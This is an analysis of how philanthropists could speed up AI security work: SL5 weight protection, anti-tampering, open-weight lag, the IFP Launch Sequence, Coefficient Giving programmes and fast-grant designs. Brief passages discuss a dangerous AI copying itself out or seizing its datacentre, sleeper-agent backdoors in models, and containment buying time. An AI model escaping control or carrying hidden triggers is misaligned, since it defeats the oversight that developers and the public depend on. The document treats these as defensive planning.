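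Game theorists call a simple version of this problem the *volunteer's dilemma*. Suppose that n parties would each gain b from a measure, that any of them could provide it alone at a cost of c, and that they decide without consulting each other. A party that pays ends up with b − c. A party that waits gets b for nothing unless all the others wait too. If each waits with probability q, the two choices are equally attractive when

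q^(n−1) = c/b,

and the chance that nobody pays is then q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If the cost is half the benefit, that chance is 25% with two parties and about 35% with three. So when philanthropists join companies and governments as possible payers, the measure can become *less* likely to get funded.

Unlike funders in the model, real funders can talk to each other and share the cost. The result shows why it can help for one funder to commit publicly to a specific part of the work. Expressing only vague interest could do harm by encouraging the others to wait.

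It makes sense for a funder to wait when someone else really will pay. Chaver gives defence against AI-assisted hacking a lower priority partly because she expects the American government and a fund OpenAI set up to support it. She does not expect the same support for defence against AI that runs without permission.

### From a report to a working system

Chaver describes three stages between identifying a security problem and solving it. Policy researchers define the problem and propose solutions. Engineers then turn a proposal into something that works. Finally, companies adopt it, perhaps because someone sells it to them, an industry standard or open-source software includes it, or the law requires it.

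Location verification, a way to check where advanced chips are, went through all three stages. IAPS was the first to promote it publicly, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan later mentioned it, and Nvidia then developed it as a feature. Nvidia already made the chips, so nobody had to found a new organisation to do the engineering.

RAND's security levels show how an idea can appear to reach the last stage early. Chaver calls RAND's report on the levels a voluntary industry standard because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all refer to it in their policies. But the companies could cite Security Level 5 (SL5) before anyone had built a system that met it.

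The biggest gap outside the companies is at the engineering stage. Chaver considers policy research the most mature stage, where several organisations produce respected work and could take on more staff. Developers employ many engineers, but they concentrate on urgent, short-term needs. She finds that many published policy proposals have no outside organisation doing the engineering.

All the causes of neglect apply at this stage. A policy group can produce a useful report with a few researchers, but an engineering group needs people who understand everything from chips to software, and others who can attack the result as a state would. It also needs help from developers, who can't use a device that doesn't fit their systems, however secure it is. It has to pay for all this before it has anything to sell.

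Adoption also has gaps, including a lack of industry meetings and of technical standards that legislators could use. Some of these gaps result from the engineering gap, because it is hard to write a precise standard for something nobody has tested. The SL5 Task Force tries to avoid delaying adoption by consulting developers and national security specialists while the design can still change.

Chaver suggests three kinds of organisation that could do the engineering. A nonprofit can develop technology and give it away, as the Lean FRO does with software for computer-checked proofs. A consultancy such as Amodo Design can build a prototype to someone else's specification, either to show officials what is possible or to give a manufacturer a starting point. A startup such as Irregular can develop products and sell them. Parts of SL5 that no customer wants yet suit a nonprofit or consultancy better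 than a startup, which would be under pressure to drop them.

AI Lab Watch recommends that an engineering group start with work that future AI won't speed up much and work that will let AI do the rest. It also reports an impression from security specialists that nobody could get SL5 running in less than about two years without prohibitive expense. Funding more policy papers while nobody is building anything may not shorten that time.

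### How much time protection would buy

Chaver lists the objection that a superintelligent AI could get round any protection, so people should work only on making AI want the right things. Thiergart agrees that nobody can contain such a system indefinitely, but replies that strong containment could stop it from immediately copying itself elsewhere or taking over its datacentre, which would give people time to find a better solution.

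That reply depends on a useful period between the arrival of AI that would be dangerous if it got out and the arrival of AI that nobody can contain. Security could give researchers time for a great deal of alignment work if that period lasts two years, but perhaps very little if it lasts two weeks. Chaver adds that security matters most if dangerous AI arrives before anyone has solved alignment, which is also when the extra time would be most useful.

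A more ordinary worry is that attackers can always fool people. The hacking group Lapsus$ got into Nvidia by deceiving its staff, and took source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords. Ladish gives this example but still considers weight security one of the most tractable problems in AI safety, because it needs no new fundamental science. Ladish and the survey respondents who doubted that $10 million would achieve much could both be right if the work is well understood but very expensive.

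A harder objection is that security protects only a short lead if an open-weight model, which anyone can download, soon matches the guarded one. The researcher Sebastian Raschka measured this lead by finding when a closed model first matched each open-weight model's score, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his work. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Most of the others had been two to six months behind when they came out.

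The lead is longer for hacking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026 and found that China's GLM-5.3 had reached the level of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

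Rivals can also catch up by training their own models on a closed model's answers, which is called *distillation*. Protecting the weights better doesn't prevent this, because a company has to send out answers to earn money. In July 2026, less than a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations of improper distillation by Chinese companies, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. The newsletter Interconnects disputes that distillation is the key to Chinese progress. It points to training tasks that leading American companies buy at very high prices and others can buy later at a steep discount. Either way, rivals can catch up without stealing weights. They might also steal training methods, which RAND considers far harder to contain.

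The objection is strong, but a few months can be valuable. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, GLM-5.3 gave attackers a comparable tool. A thief who had copied the weights of Mythos Preview in April could have used the model while most of those flaws were still unknown.

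Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its restrictions helped. Finding a flaw is also only the first step towards fixing it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 took fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore benefit from a head start only if they can get fixes to users before it ends.

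The published gaps may also understate what a thief could gain, because they compare only released models. A thief could take a model that its developer is still testing or has kept for its own research. AI Lab Watch argues that if thieves can immediately steal AI that greatly speeds up AI research, its developer can't slow down for safety without losing its lead. And if AI research speeds up, a six-month lead will represent much more progress than it does today.

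The supply of free models could shrink as well. Companies are waiting longer to release a model's weights after announcing it, increasingly for commercial reasons, according to @IT's summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Meta has moved from open models to a closed one, and Moonshot AI has tightened its licence terms. If more companies do the same, stealing weights will become more attractive.

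The size of the gap matters much less for protection against sabotage. Thiergart expects states to have more reason to sabotage each other's AI when they are closely matched, because a setback of weeks or months could decide who wins. A country whose rivals already have equally good models still needs to know that nobody has altered its own. The open-weight objection is therefore a reason for funders to give tampering more attention relative to theft, and to check whether a project that guards weights would also protect against tampering.

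### Whether strong security would concentrate power

If only a few people have access to the most capable AI, they may become dangerously powerful. Chaver includes this among the reasonable arguments against her own recommendation. Ladish shares the worry, but the risk is hard to avoid if he is right about what security requires. He thinks SL5 is achievable only with heavy government involvement, and he sees security advantages in having fewer AI projects, since each is another target. He is also quite worried about a government gaining exclusive control of the technology. He proposes a partnership between companies and government, with ways to hold the government to account, but admits he has no clear plan for one.

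Some security measures would make it harder to abuse power. For example, the draft SL5 standard's two-person rule and ban on unapproved code would prevent one executive or official from easily altering the model in secret. These rules don't help if the people in charge agree to misuse the model. Funders concerned about this risk could favour designs that let outsiders check what a model is doing without giving them its weights.

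Chaver also mentions that better security could provoke a pre-emptive strike. A state that can't keep up by stealing a rival's AI may decide to destroy it instead. She doesn't respond to this concern. The danger would be smaller if each side could verify what the other was building, which is one use for the datacentre work on her shortlist.

### Whether the companies should pay

AI companies could afford to spend far more on security than any foundation. Anthropic and OpenAI have valuations close to $1 trillion, according to @IT, and the theft of their best models would hurt them badly. A funder could reasonably ask why a charity should spend anything on protecting their property.

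Ladish expects AI companies' incentives to take them to SL3 and perhaps, for some, SL4. Even very rich companies have reasons to stop there. As @IT notes, they have to keep growing and sell their models at a profit to justify their valuations, so protecting the public still competes with products for money and time. They can also fall behind their rivals.

The objection is right about much of the cost. A company should pay for its own guards, buildings and staff checks, and a grant for something it would have bought anyway saves no time. Philanthropic money is more useful for work that would help every developer but none has enough reason to fund alone, such as a common standard, a prototype anyone can copy, or tests whose results rivals would trust. A funder can ask each developer whether it already plans to do the work, when it would finish, and whether it would share it. If one would finish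 on time and share the result, the grant is unnecessary.

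## From an endorsed idea to an organisation that does the work

When no company will build an agreed measure in time, somebody else has to. The work needs a detailed plan, a person to lead it and an organisation to employ the staff. If nobody has started the work, each month spent putting these in place delays its completion by a month.

### Paying for the plan

IFP tries to get plans written through the Launch Sequence. It invited people to write the first proposals, but since January 2026 anyone has been able to send in a pitch of 200 to 400 words. Applicants have to describe a problem, explain why the market won't solve it fast enough, and propose a concrete solution. If the pitch is good, IFP asks for an outline. If the outline is promising, IFP staff and outside experts help the applicant turn it into a plan of under 2,000 words. Getting from accepted pitch to publication should take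 8 to 14 weeks. The applicant then receives a $10,000 honorarium and introductions to funders, policymakers and possible co-founders.

Authors don't have to run the projects they propose. An ordinary grant applicant has to spot a gap, design a project to fill it and be the right person to lead it, and few people can do all three. IFP will publish a plan by someone who can do only the first two, then help look for someone to lead the project. It takes no stake in any company that results.

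A hundred published plans would cost only $1 million in honoraria, plus IFP's staff time. Getting them written may still be slow. IFP's list shows one plan published since the call opened, about 18 weeks later, and it is about delivering precision medicines rather than AI safety.

### What happened to the 16 plans of 2025

IFP described the first round's results in January 2026, five months after publishing most of the plans. Its account covers nine of the 16 plans.

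| Plan | What IFP reported | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| X-Labs (funding for large AI science projects) | A billion-dollar National Science Foundation programme and a bipartisan bill | New money and legislation |
| Biotech's Lost Archive | A philanthropic fund to buy companies' drug-approval documents | New money |
| The Great Refactor | Grants to explore founding a nonprofit | New money |
| The Replication Engine | A bill in draft, and authors building a tool to replicate research | Legislation, continuing work |
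| The Infinity Project | Author building mathematical tools at DARPA | Continuing work |
| A Sprint Toward Security Level 5 | Author working on SL5 at RAND | Continuing work |
| Pathogen detection | Author expanding detection at the Nucleic Acid Observatory | Continuing work |
| Mapping the Brain for Alignment | Author making brain mapping cheaper at E11 Bio | Continuing work |
| A Million Times More Data | Authors developing ways to control the use of data at OpenMined | Continuing work |

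IFP made these claims itself while recruiting new authors. Even if they are all correct, only the first four rows describe something new that a plan may have caused. Sella Nevo was already studying the security of model weights at RAND before he wrote the SL5 plan, so his work there is little evidence that the plan saved any time.

The biggest results are in science funding. IFP reported new money for only one of the seven security plans, the Great Refactor. It reported nothing about three others, on AI for cyber defence, hidden "sleeper agents" in AI models, and hardware that can verify how people use AI. Some of these may have made progress that IFP left out, and five months is a short time for proposals that mostly needed the American government to act. IFP has since widened the programme to include projects that philanthropists can fund alone, and now puts more effort into vetting.

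### The Great Refactor

The Great Refactor is a plan to remove a common kind of flaw from free software that much of the economy relies on. Programs written in C and C++ can read or write parts of a computer's memory they should not touch, and attackers exploit these errors to crash machines or run their own code. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) attributes around 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code to such memory errors. Rust, a newer language, enforces strict rules about memory before a program runs. Engineers have long wanted to rewrite old code in Rust, but doing so took too much skilled labour.

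In his plan, Herbie Bradley proposed using AI to translate 100 million lines of code before 2030 for $100 million, or $1 a line. Wallach (2026) cited an industry estimate of $1 trillion for rewriting a billion lines, or $1,000 a line.

IFP estimates that the project would save about $2 billion. It assumes that an exploited flaw costs $4.8 million on average, that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, and that fixing a flaw costs $3,000. Preventing one flaw is therefore worth

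0.005 × $4,800,000 + $3,000 = $27,000.

Memory errors make up 70% of flaws, so if the code has roughly one flaw of any kind per thousand lines, the savings total about $2 billion. This estimate depends heavily on the share of flaws that attackers exploit. If they exploit 0.1% instead of 0.5%, the savings fall to about $0.55 billion, still more than five times the cost.

A team of a few dozen people would start with libraries that many programs depend on and few people maintain, choosing those with enough tests to show whether a Rust translation works. After checking that the new code behaves like the old, the team would help volunteer maintainers and major users switch. IFP warns that many maintainers don't know Rust well, and that organisations often keep running old software after a safer version exists.

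By January 2026 Bradley had the grants to explore founding a nonprofit. The $100 million still had to come from government or private funders, according to daily.dev's *AI Code Transforms C to Rust for Safer Software*, a summary of an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The nonprofit does not appear to have launched since.

In the meantime, translation became much easier. The IEEE Spectrum article put the limit of reliable AI translation, with human oversight, at about 5,000 lines. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports that by the end of October, AI agents had moved 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. At that rate, one team would need five and a half years to translate 100 million lines, and ten teams would need about seven months.

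Those figures are too optimistic for the libraries Bradley has in mind. Botmonster Tech says one person with AI agents can now move a big project if its tests are good, but many neglected libraries have poor tests. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Google's AI rewrite of giflib, an image-processing library, still needed human oversight. Rust also doesn't prevent every kind of mistake. The Rust tools in Ubuntu, a popular Linux operating system, have drawn 44 security advisories, though none for a memory bug.

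So the lack of an organisation has probably not delayed translation much, because other people's progress has brought that work forward anyway. It may have delayed adoption more. IFP partly foresaw this in 2025, when it advised against building elaborate translation tools because general AI models would probably soon make them unnecessary. A funder who backed the project today should spend most of the money on testing the new code and helping maintainers adopt it.

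### When no founder applies

Bradley was at least willing to explore founding an organisation. Many agreed measures have nobody like that, so a funder who relies on *passive grantmaking* (choosing among the applications and renewals that come in) will never fund them.

The alternative is *active grantmaking*. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's team on AI governance and policy, describes it as defining a project that would fill an important gap, finding a suitable founder, and persuading that person to take the money and build it. The project changes to fit the founder's strengths and opinions. His examples of gaps in security include software that would let a developer do nearly all its work on a model under confidential computing, and router software that would help the developer detect and block an attempt to send the model's weights out of the building.

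Muehlhauser thinks the method has been very successful, though this is a funder's assessment of its own work. He also says it takes much more staff time than passive grantmaking. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a grantmaker needs 60 hours to assess a $6 million renewal, or 10 hours per million dollars. Defining a project and searching for a founder takes 300 hours, and one attempt in three succeeds, so each new organisation takes an average of 900 hours. If its first grant is $3 million, that is 300 hours per million dollars, thirty times as much as for the renewal.

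A funder with too few grantmakers will therefore be tempted to fund only renewals. In 2026, for instance, two of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, enough to fund more than 20 of the new organisations in the example. But a renewal can pay for work that another donor would have funded anyway, while a new organisation may start work on a measure years before anyone else would have. The extra hours that grantmakers spend on a new organisation are also mostly needed only once, because if it succeeds, its second grant is a renewal.

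People other than grantmakers can put in some of these hours. Coefficient Giving has advertised for recruiters to help its teams find founders, and offered $5,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate.

### Programmes that look for leaders

A funder can also invite possible leaders to come forward before they have a finished plan. The table compares the terms of three such programmes.

| Programme | What it pays for | Length |
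|---|---|---|
| Navigators (Coefficient Giving) | A salary matching the person's current one, up to a cap, plus research costs | 6 months to 2 years |
| Project Tailwind, pre-seed (Coefficient Giving) | $200,000 to $2 million to test an idea and build a team | 9 to 18 months |
| Project Tailwind, seed | $2 million to $20 million to launch and grow an organisation | 18 to 36 months |
| Project Tailwind, scale | $20 million to $200 million or more for an exceptional team or a proven organisation | No set length |
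| Surplus (Manifund and Mox) | Seed money and advice for software start-ups | 3 months |

Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* is for people who know security but have no project yet. It invites individuals and teams of up to three. The first cohort will mainly work on the problems from Abbey Chaver's shortlist, such as tampering and the theft of model weights. Suitable applicants might have built facilities to the SL5 standard, studied hidden backdoors in models, or worked on security for a large cloud company. Participants get help from advisers and grantmakers, and should ideally finish with a plan for an organisation that could grow to spend $10 million or more.

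Joining the programme doesn't guarantee a grant. A participant who finds no good project can start a team inside an existing organisation or take a job at one, so the field may still gain a security specialist. Participants can also start companies, and Coefficient Giving will introduce them to investors without taking a stake.

Project Tailwind is for people closer to starting. Promising candidates send a proposal and then pitch it at a short meeting, and especially strong ones go straight to the meeting, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A founder whose idea is working after three months can apply for the next stage immediately. Coefficient Giving automatically rejects submissions that don't directly address catastrophic risks from AI, or that its systems flag as AI-written, and it doesn't expect to answer everyone. It also looks for candidates through talent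 scouts, pitch days and a bounty for referrals, according to *About Project Tailwind*. It does not appear to have announced any awards by early December, three months after the call opened.

Atlas Computing, run by Evan Miyazono, works on an earlier stage. Miyazono wants to raise money for full-time "field strategists", who would find problems that fit nobody's existing job, define them, and make it easy for the right person to take them on. IFP leaves the same work to freelancers, who can sell it an idea and move on. A full-time strategist has more time to ask companies and officials what they are already doing, but somebody has to pay the strategist's salary even in a year when no founder turns up.

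Older incubators give a little evidence about results. Catalyze, which ran a pilot in London in the winter of 2024/25, presented eleven new AI safety organisations, "a number" of which had already received initial funding. Surplus had raised $1.5 million for its first batch and interviewed 20 founders within about a month of launching, its organiser wrote in *Find funding fast*. These figures suggest that programmes can produce organisations quickly, but not whether any of those organisations brought a safety measure forward.

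The time a future founder spends exploring must also fit before the need date. The tamper-resistant module in the earlier example takes four years, including six months to recruit a team. If a Navigator starts in January 2027 and prepares for a year, as Coefficient Giving expects most participants to do, the module is ready at the start of 2032 instead of 2031. Recruiting the team during that year would bring the date forward to mid-2031. The preparation is still worthwhile if it stops the founder from designing a module that no developer can use.

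### Starting with $160 million

Most of these programmes start small and expand what works. Coefficient Giving instead began with a large commitment to Resolution, a nonprofit that tries to give alignment a firmer theoretical basis. Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, leads it. The organisation began in June 2026 under the name Sequent and announced its grant in July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

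Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on Resolution's hiring and its need for computing. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. It is the only funder so far, though Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources if it can show that AI speeds up its research.

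The founders wanted a large organisation from the beginning because they expect progress in one branch of theory to fill gaps in another. In its launch announcement, Resolution points out that groups in separate organisations might share ideas only every six months, which is about six times in total if superintelligence arrives in three years. AI developers may also refuse to give their best models to outsiders who lack good security, and a large organisation can spread the cost of security over many projects.

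The case for large grants may be even stronger for security hardware. A founder with $2 million might have to finish designing a chip before paying anyone to study the building it will go in. A founder with $50 million could start both at once, which saves time if both are slow. A large grant saves little time when each task has to wait for the one before, as in the example of the module.

Resolution is a better example of how to start an organisation than of agreed safety work. It describes its research as a portfolio of bets that could all fail, and many informed people would choose different ones. It also counts evidence that alignment is hard as a useful result, so a funder can't judge it only by whether it solves alignment.

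Resolution could start quickly because its founders brought colleagues with them from the AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that applies mathematical theory to how models learn. That saved months of recruiting, but some of the work was already under way elsewhere. If Resolution employs 40 people and half would have done similar research anyway, the grant has added 20 researchers, plus whatever the other 20 gain from more computing power and closer contact with each other. Resolution aims for 40 to 80 staff within two years, and admits that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers who could found other organisations. It doesn't plan to train people who still need much supervision, so it won't produce new researchers to replace the experienced ones it hires.

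Making the $52 million conditional makes sense because an organisation can only use so much money well within a given time (its *absorptive capacity*). If good candidates are scarce, Resolution doesn't have to lower its standards to spend the full amount, and Coefficient Giving can use the rest elsewhere. Coefficient Giving is still committing a base of $108 million to an organisation with no record of its own, though its leaders have long records.

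### Choosing a legal form

The legal form of a new organisation affects how soon it gets money and how easily others adopt its work. Coefficient Giving finds it easiest to fund nonprofits. It will also consider a public-benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its charter, but expects this to add some time and complexity. People can receive pre-seed money before they have a legal entity, but for a seed grant they need to set one up or find a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives the money for them. Using a sponsor avoids the wait for a new charity's paperwork.

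A **focused research organisation** is a nonprofit with one technical goal and a limited life. For the Great Refactor, IFP preferred this model to a DARPA project, a new team within government, or a federally funded research centre, because independence would help to attract good engineers, private donors could contribute, and the staff could change direction as AI improved. The limited life is a problem for software, because somebody has to maintain the new code after the organisation closes.

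A **contractor** that already has engineers can start as soon as it has a client with a clear specification. A client who also wants the result adopted has to write that into the contract, because otherwise the contractor can finish the job without anyone using it. A **start-up** has the strongest reason to get its product adopted, because it goes bankrupt if nobody buys, but this also pushes it to build what customers want now.

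Several kinds of organisation have worked on memory safety, so they can be roughly compared. Prossimo, a project of the nonprofit Internet Security Research Group, was still building its tools in 2023. Prossimo's *Four Years of Momentum* (2026) reports that its replacement for sudo, the command that gives a Linux user an administrator's powers, became Ubuntu's default in late 2025. The work took more than two years, but millions of users now have the safer version.

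Universities tend to be slower because they are developing methods. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, is funding a three-year PhD on automatically translating C to Rust (Rudra, 2026, *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation*). A similar DARPA-supported project at several universities aims to produce code that can be mathematically proved correct (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*). AI may be able to translate most old code before either project ends, but a reliable way to prove that a translation is correct would still be useful.

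Companies can move fastest on their own software. *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how Google's staff rewrote giflib, a library the company depends on, so they didn't have to persuade an outside customer first. Companies can also pool their efforts through groups such as Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in June 2026. Its members contribute engineers and money to a shared team that fixes flaws in critical open-source software. Each member benefits from the repairs, but the team fixes individual vulnerabilities, whereas a rewrite removes a whole class of them.

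In these cases, adoption depended less on legal form than on whether the people doing the work controlled the software or had a good relationship with those who did. Sometimes it is best not to start a new organisation. Coefficient Giving strongly recommends that founders first talk to people already working on the problem, and it will fund a new team inside an existing organisation, which already has a bank account, a payroll and a reputation.

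### Who chooses what gets built

Active grantmaking gives funders more power over a field than reading applications does. Besides refusing ideas, a funder who defines a project and recruits its leader decides what other people spend their careers on. Coefficient Giving chose the problems for the first Navigators cohort, decides which Tailwind founders to back, and is Resolution's only funder. Manifund estimates that it accounts for more than half of what six of the largest funders expected to give in 2026.

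The people who write plans and the people who fund them are also a small group. In 2026 Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney, author of the X-Labs plan, to lead its AI policy work in Washington. Someone who has turned an idea into a billion-dollar programme is an obvious hire, but each such move leaves fewer experienced people outside the main funder to disagree with it.

More donors may not bring more variety. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, will have an outsized influence on where Anthropic's staff give. Coefficient Giving grew out of the same movement. It is also Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses, so some of the journalism about AI safety donors depends on money from one of them.

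If the largest funder picks the wrong project, the mistake can last for years. People who notice it may be reluctant to say so because they hope for grants themselves, and the new organisation will keep applying for renewals. Coefficient Giving allows some disagreement, since Tailwind accepts ideas not on its list and Resolution will pass on a small part of its grant to other researchers. But a founder with a better idea still has to convince the same few people.

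The risk is smaller for agreed measures, but it returns when someone has to choose a design. A funder can publish its description of the gap before recruiting anyone, and ask critics and future users what is wrong with it. It can also list the plans that never found a leader, which would show other funders where to look. IFP's account of the 2025 plans lists only successes.

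## Making grant decisions faster

A founder with a good plan usually can't hire anyone until a funder pays, so a slow decision can delay the measure itself.

### Where the time goes

The wait between application and payment has four parts:

wait = queue + investigation + approval + transfer.

The *queue* lasts until somebody starts work on the application. During the *investigation*, a grantmaker questions the applicant, calls referees and works out a budget. *Approval* is the time colleagues or the donor take to agree, and *transfer* covers the contract, legal checks and payment.

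The queue depends heavily on how long investigations take. Suppose applications reach one grantmaker at random times, an investigation lasts two weeks on average, and the grantmaker is busy 90% of the time. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time before an investigation starts is

queue = investigation × load ÷ (1 − load),

which comes to 18 weeks. If the average investigation falls to a week and a half, the load falls to 67.5% and the queue to about three weeks. Saving half a week per investigation has then cut the whole wait by about 15 weeks. Real grantmakers don't take applications in strict order, and quick answers may attract more applicants, so the true saving would probably be smaller. Still, an overworked funder can gain much more from shorter investigations than the hours alone suggest.

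Approval is faster when fewer people have to agree. Sending the money is harder to speed up, because a charity must check that it can legally pay the recipient. The Survival and Flourishing Fund pays most of its emergency grants within a month of approving them. It can't support an individual who has no fiscal sponsor, so individuals can save time by arranging one before they apply.

### What Coefficient Giving changed

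In 2026 Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations and removed steps that caused delays, especially for grants clearly above its funding bar. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The funder hasn't published its average decision time before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much time this saved.

Larger grants that last several years also save time, because recipients don't have to reapply as often. Two grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to get useful work from AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Epoch AI's $68 million renewal covers three years and provides over two and a half times as much per year as Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four. Epoch AI plans to roughly triple its capacity.

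A three-year grant replaces three yearly ones, so it spares the funder two renewals. At the 60 hours per renewal assumed in the earlier example, that frees 120 hours, or 40% of the time needed for one founder search. But the funder also loses two chances to notice that a project has gone wrong. It can keep some control by making later payments depend on results or hiring, as Coefficient Giving did with part of its grant to Resolution.

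### Ten million dollars in twelve days

Coefficient Giving's fastest published decision took 12 days from the first conversation to the approval of an initial $10 million. The money was for an institute that Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto mathematician who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, wanted to found to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

Tsimerman had only just taken leave from the university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. On 8 September, Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that he was instead launching the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. The institute would bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with the people who build the most advanced models. Its first full research semester starts in January 2027, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician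 races to help establish safe superintelligence*.

So even with a decision in 12 days, the main work begins about four months after the announcement. The fast decision may still have mattered, because professors normally arrange leave by the semester. A decision three months later would have come in late autumn, when many of them would already have agreed to teach in the spring, and the institute could have lost a whole semester. Where a project depends on an academic calendar, a budget cycle or a chip's design deadline, a short delay in funding can cause a long delay in the work.

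The funder had unusually little to find out. A Fields Medal is strong public evidence of mathematical ability, though not of ability to run an institute. Funders also knew the co-founder, Andrew Critch, well. Critch had helped design the Survival and Flourishing Fund's system for fast grants and was one of the people who could make them. An unknown founder with an equally good plan might have needed far longer to convince a funder. The $10 million was also only a first payment, and Jackson reported in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* that the institute was still looking for other funders. A funder can decide quickly on a first payment if it leaves the larger commitment for later.

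### Faster designs elsewhere

The best-documented experiment in quick funding is Fast Grants, which Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu started in April 2020 to pay for research on COVID-19. They described the results in Future (2021). The application form took less than half an hour to fill in. Scientists had an answer within 48 hours in the first round and within two weeks in later rounds, which often required a closer look at earlier results. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, normally takes 200 to 600 days.

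In 2020 the founders raised more than $50 million and made more than 260 grants. Their 20 reviewers each worked perhaps 20 to 40 hours and had more than 6,000 applications to review between them, which allowed at most about eight minutes of reviewing per application. At least three people read every application that won a grant, but they did not have to agree. The founders wanted projects that one or two reviewers thought very much worth funding.

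Strict eligibility rules made this possible. Only scientists who ran their own research programmes and were already working on COVID-19 could apply, so universities had in effect done much of the vetting of applicants years earlier. A funder looking for somebody to start a new kind of security organisation can't rely on earlier vetting like this.

When the founders later asked recipients what difference the money had made, 32% said it had sped up their work by a few months, and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. The founders doubted the larger figure. They thought most recipients might have raised the money eventually, and guessed that the programme had brought some important work forward by about six months. Recipients also had reason to give their funder a favourable answer, and nobody compared them with rejected applicants. The programme did not affect how soon vaccines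 arrived, which mattered most.

Faster funding sometimes only moved the delay to a later approval step. Future's account describes grants for American trials of existing drugs. Very few of these trials took place, typically because university ethics boards and other administrators were slow to approve them. By contrast, grants to laboratories that track new variants helped increase this tracking in the United States roughly sixfold around the start of 2021. Those laboratories already had the machines and staff, and mainly lacked money.

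AI safety funders have tried several designs. The table gives their published times, with Fast Grants for comparison.

| Programme | Time to a decision | Size of grants |
|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants | 48 hours, later two weeks | About $190,000 on average |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | Six to eight months | About $16,000 to $2 million in 2025 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, speculation grants | One week at the fastest, with no fixed limit | About $10,000 to $520,000 in 2025 |
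| Long-Term Future Fund | No fixed time | Often enough to support one researcher |
| Astralis Foundation's 2026 call | First reply in four weeks, decision in eight | Mostly $100,000 to $2 million |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits temporary recommenders for each main round. Each recommender estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each organisation, and software combines these estimates with how much the donor trusts each recommender. In 2026, applications closed on 22 April, and anyone who missed the deadline had to wait for another round. The fund planned to announce its recommendations in September, and successful applicants could expect payment by the end of the year.

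*Speculation grants* exist for people who can't wait. About 40 individuals, called speculators, shared a budget of roughly $20 million in early 2025, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025). Each typically controls $400,000 and can approve a grant alone. The fund checks the decision afterwards. In the next main round, the recommenders judge how valuable the grant was, and the speculator's budget changes accordingly:

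new budget = old budget − grant + multiplier × judged value.

In the fund's example, a speculator with $200,000 approves a $50,000 grant, leaving $150,000. The recommenders later judge the grant to be worth as much as $33,000 of the best-spent money in the round. The donor has set the multiplier at 3, so the speculator gets back $99,000 and has a new budget of $249,000. A speculator who repeatedly picks weak projects ends up with little left to give.

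The later check also roughly measures the mistakes people make when they decide quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that speculation grants exceeded the recommenders' eventual figures by $0.59 million, out of about $7.7 million. This figure seems to leave out any applicant for whom the recommenders later proposed nothing, because the excess at seven listed organisations already adds up to $0.59 million. The true error rate may therefore be higher than the very low 8% that the figure implies. The check was also not fully independent, because at least five of the year's twelve recommenders were speculators too, although the fund excludes them from valuing their own grants.

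Speculation grants now also determine which applicants are sure of a place in the main round. Many of the grants in the 2025 list were for $10,000 to $50,000, which is enough to get an application read but too little to start a hardware project.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual researchers, accepts applications all year. One manager scores each application from −5 to +5, others may add their scores, and the fund pays if the average passes a threshold. The fund can in principle handle emergencies, but its managers, most of whom fit the work around other jobs, admit that response times vary. Lightspeed, another attempt at a quick fund, had the long-run goal of answering most applicants within two weeks. For its first round, the organisers promised only to reply in less than 60 days, with a 14-day option for those who asked, according to *Launching Lightspeed Grants*.

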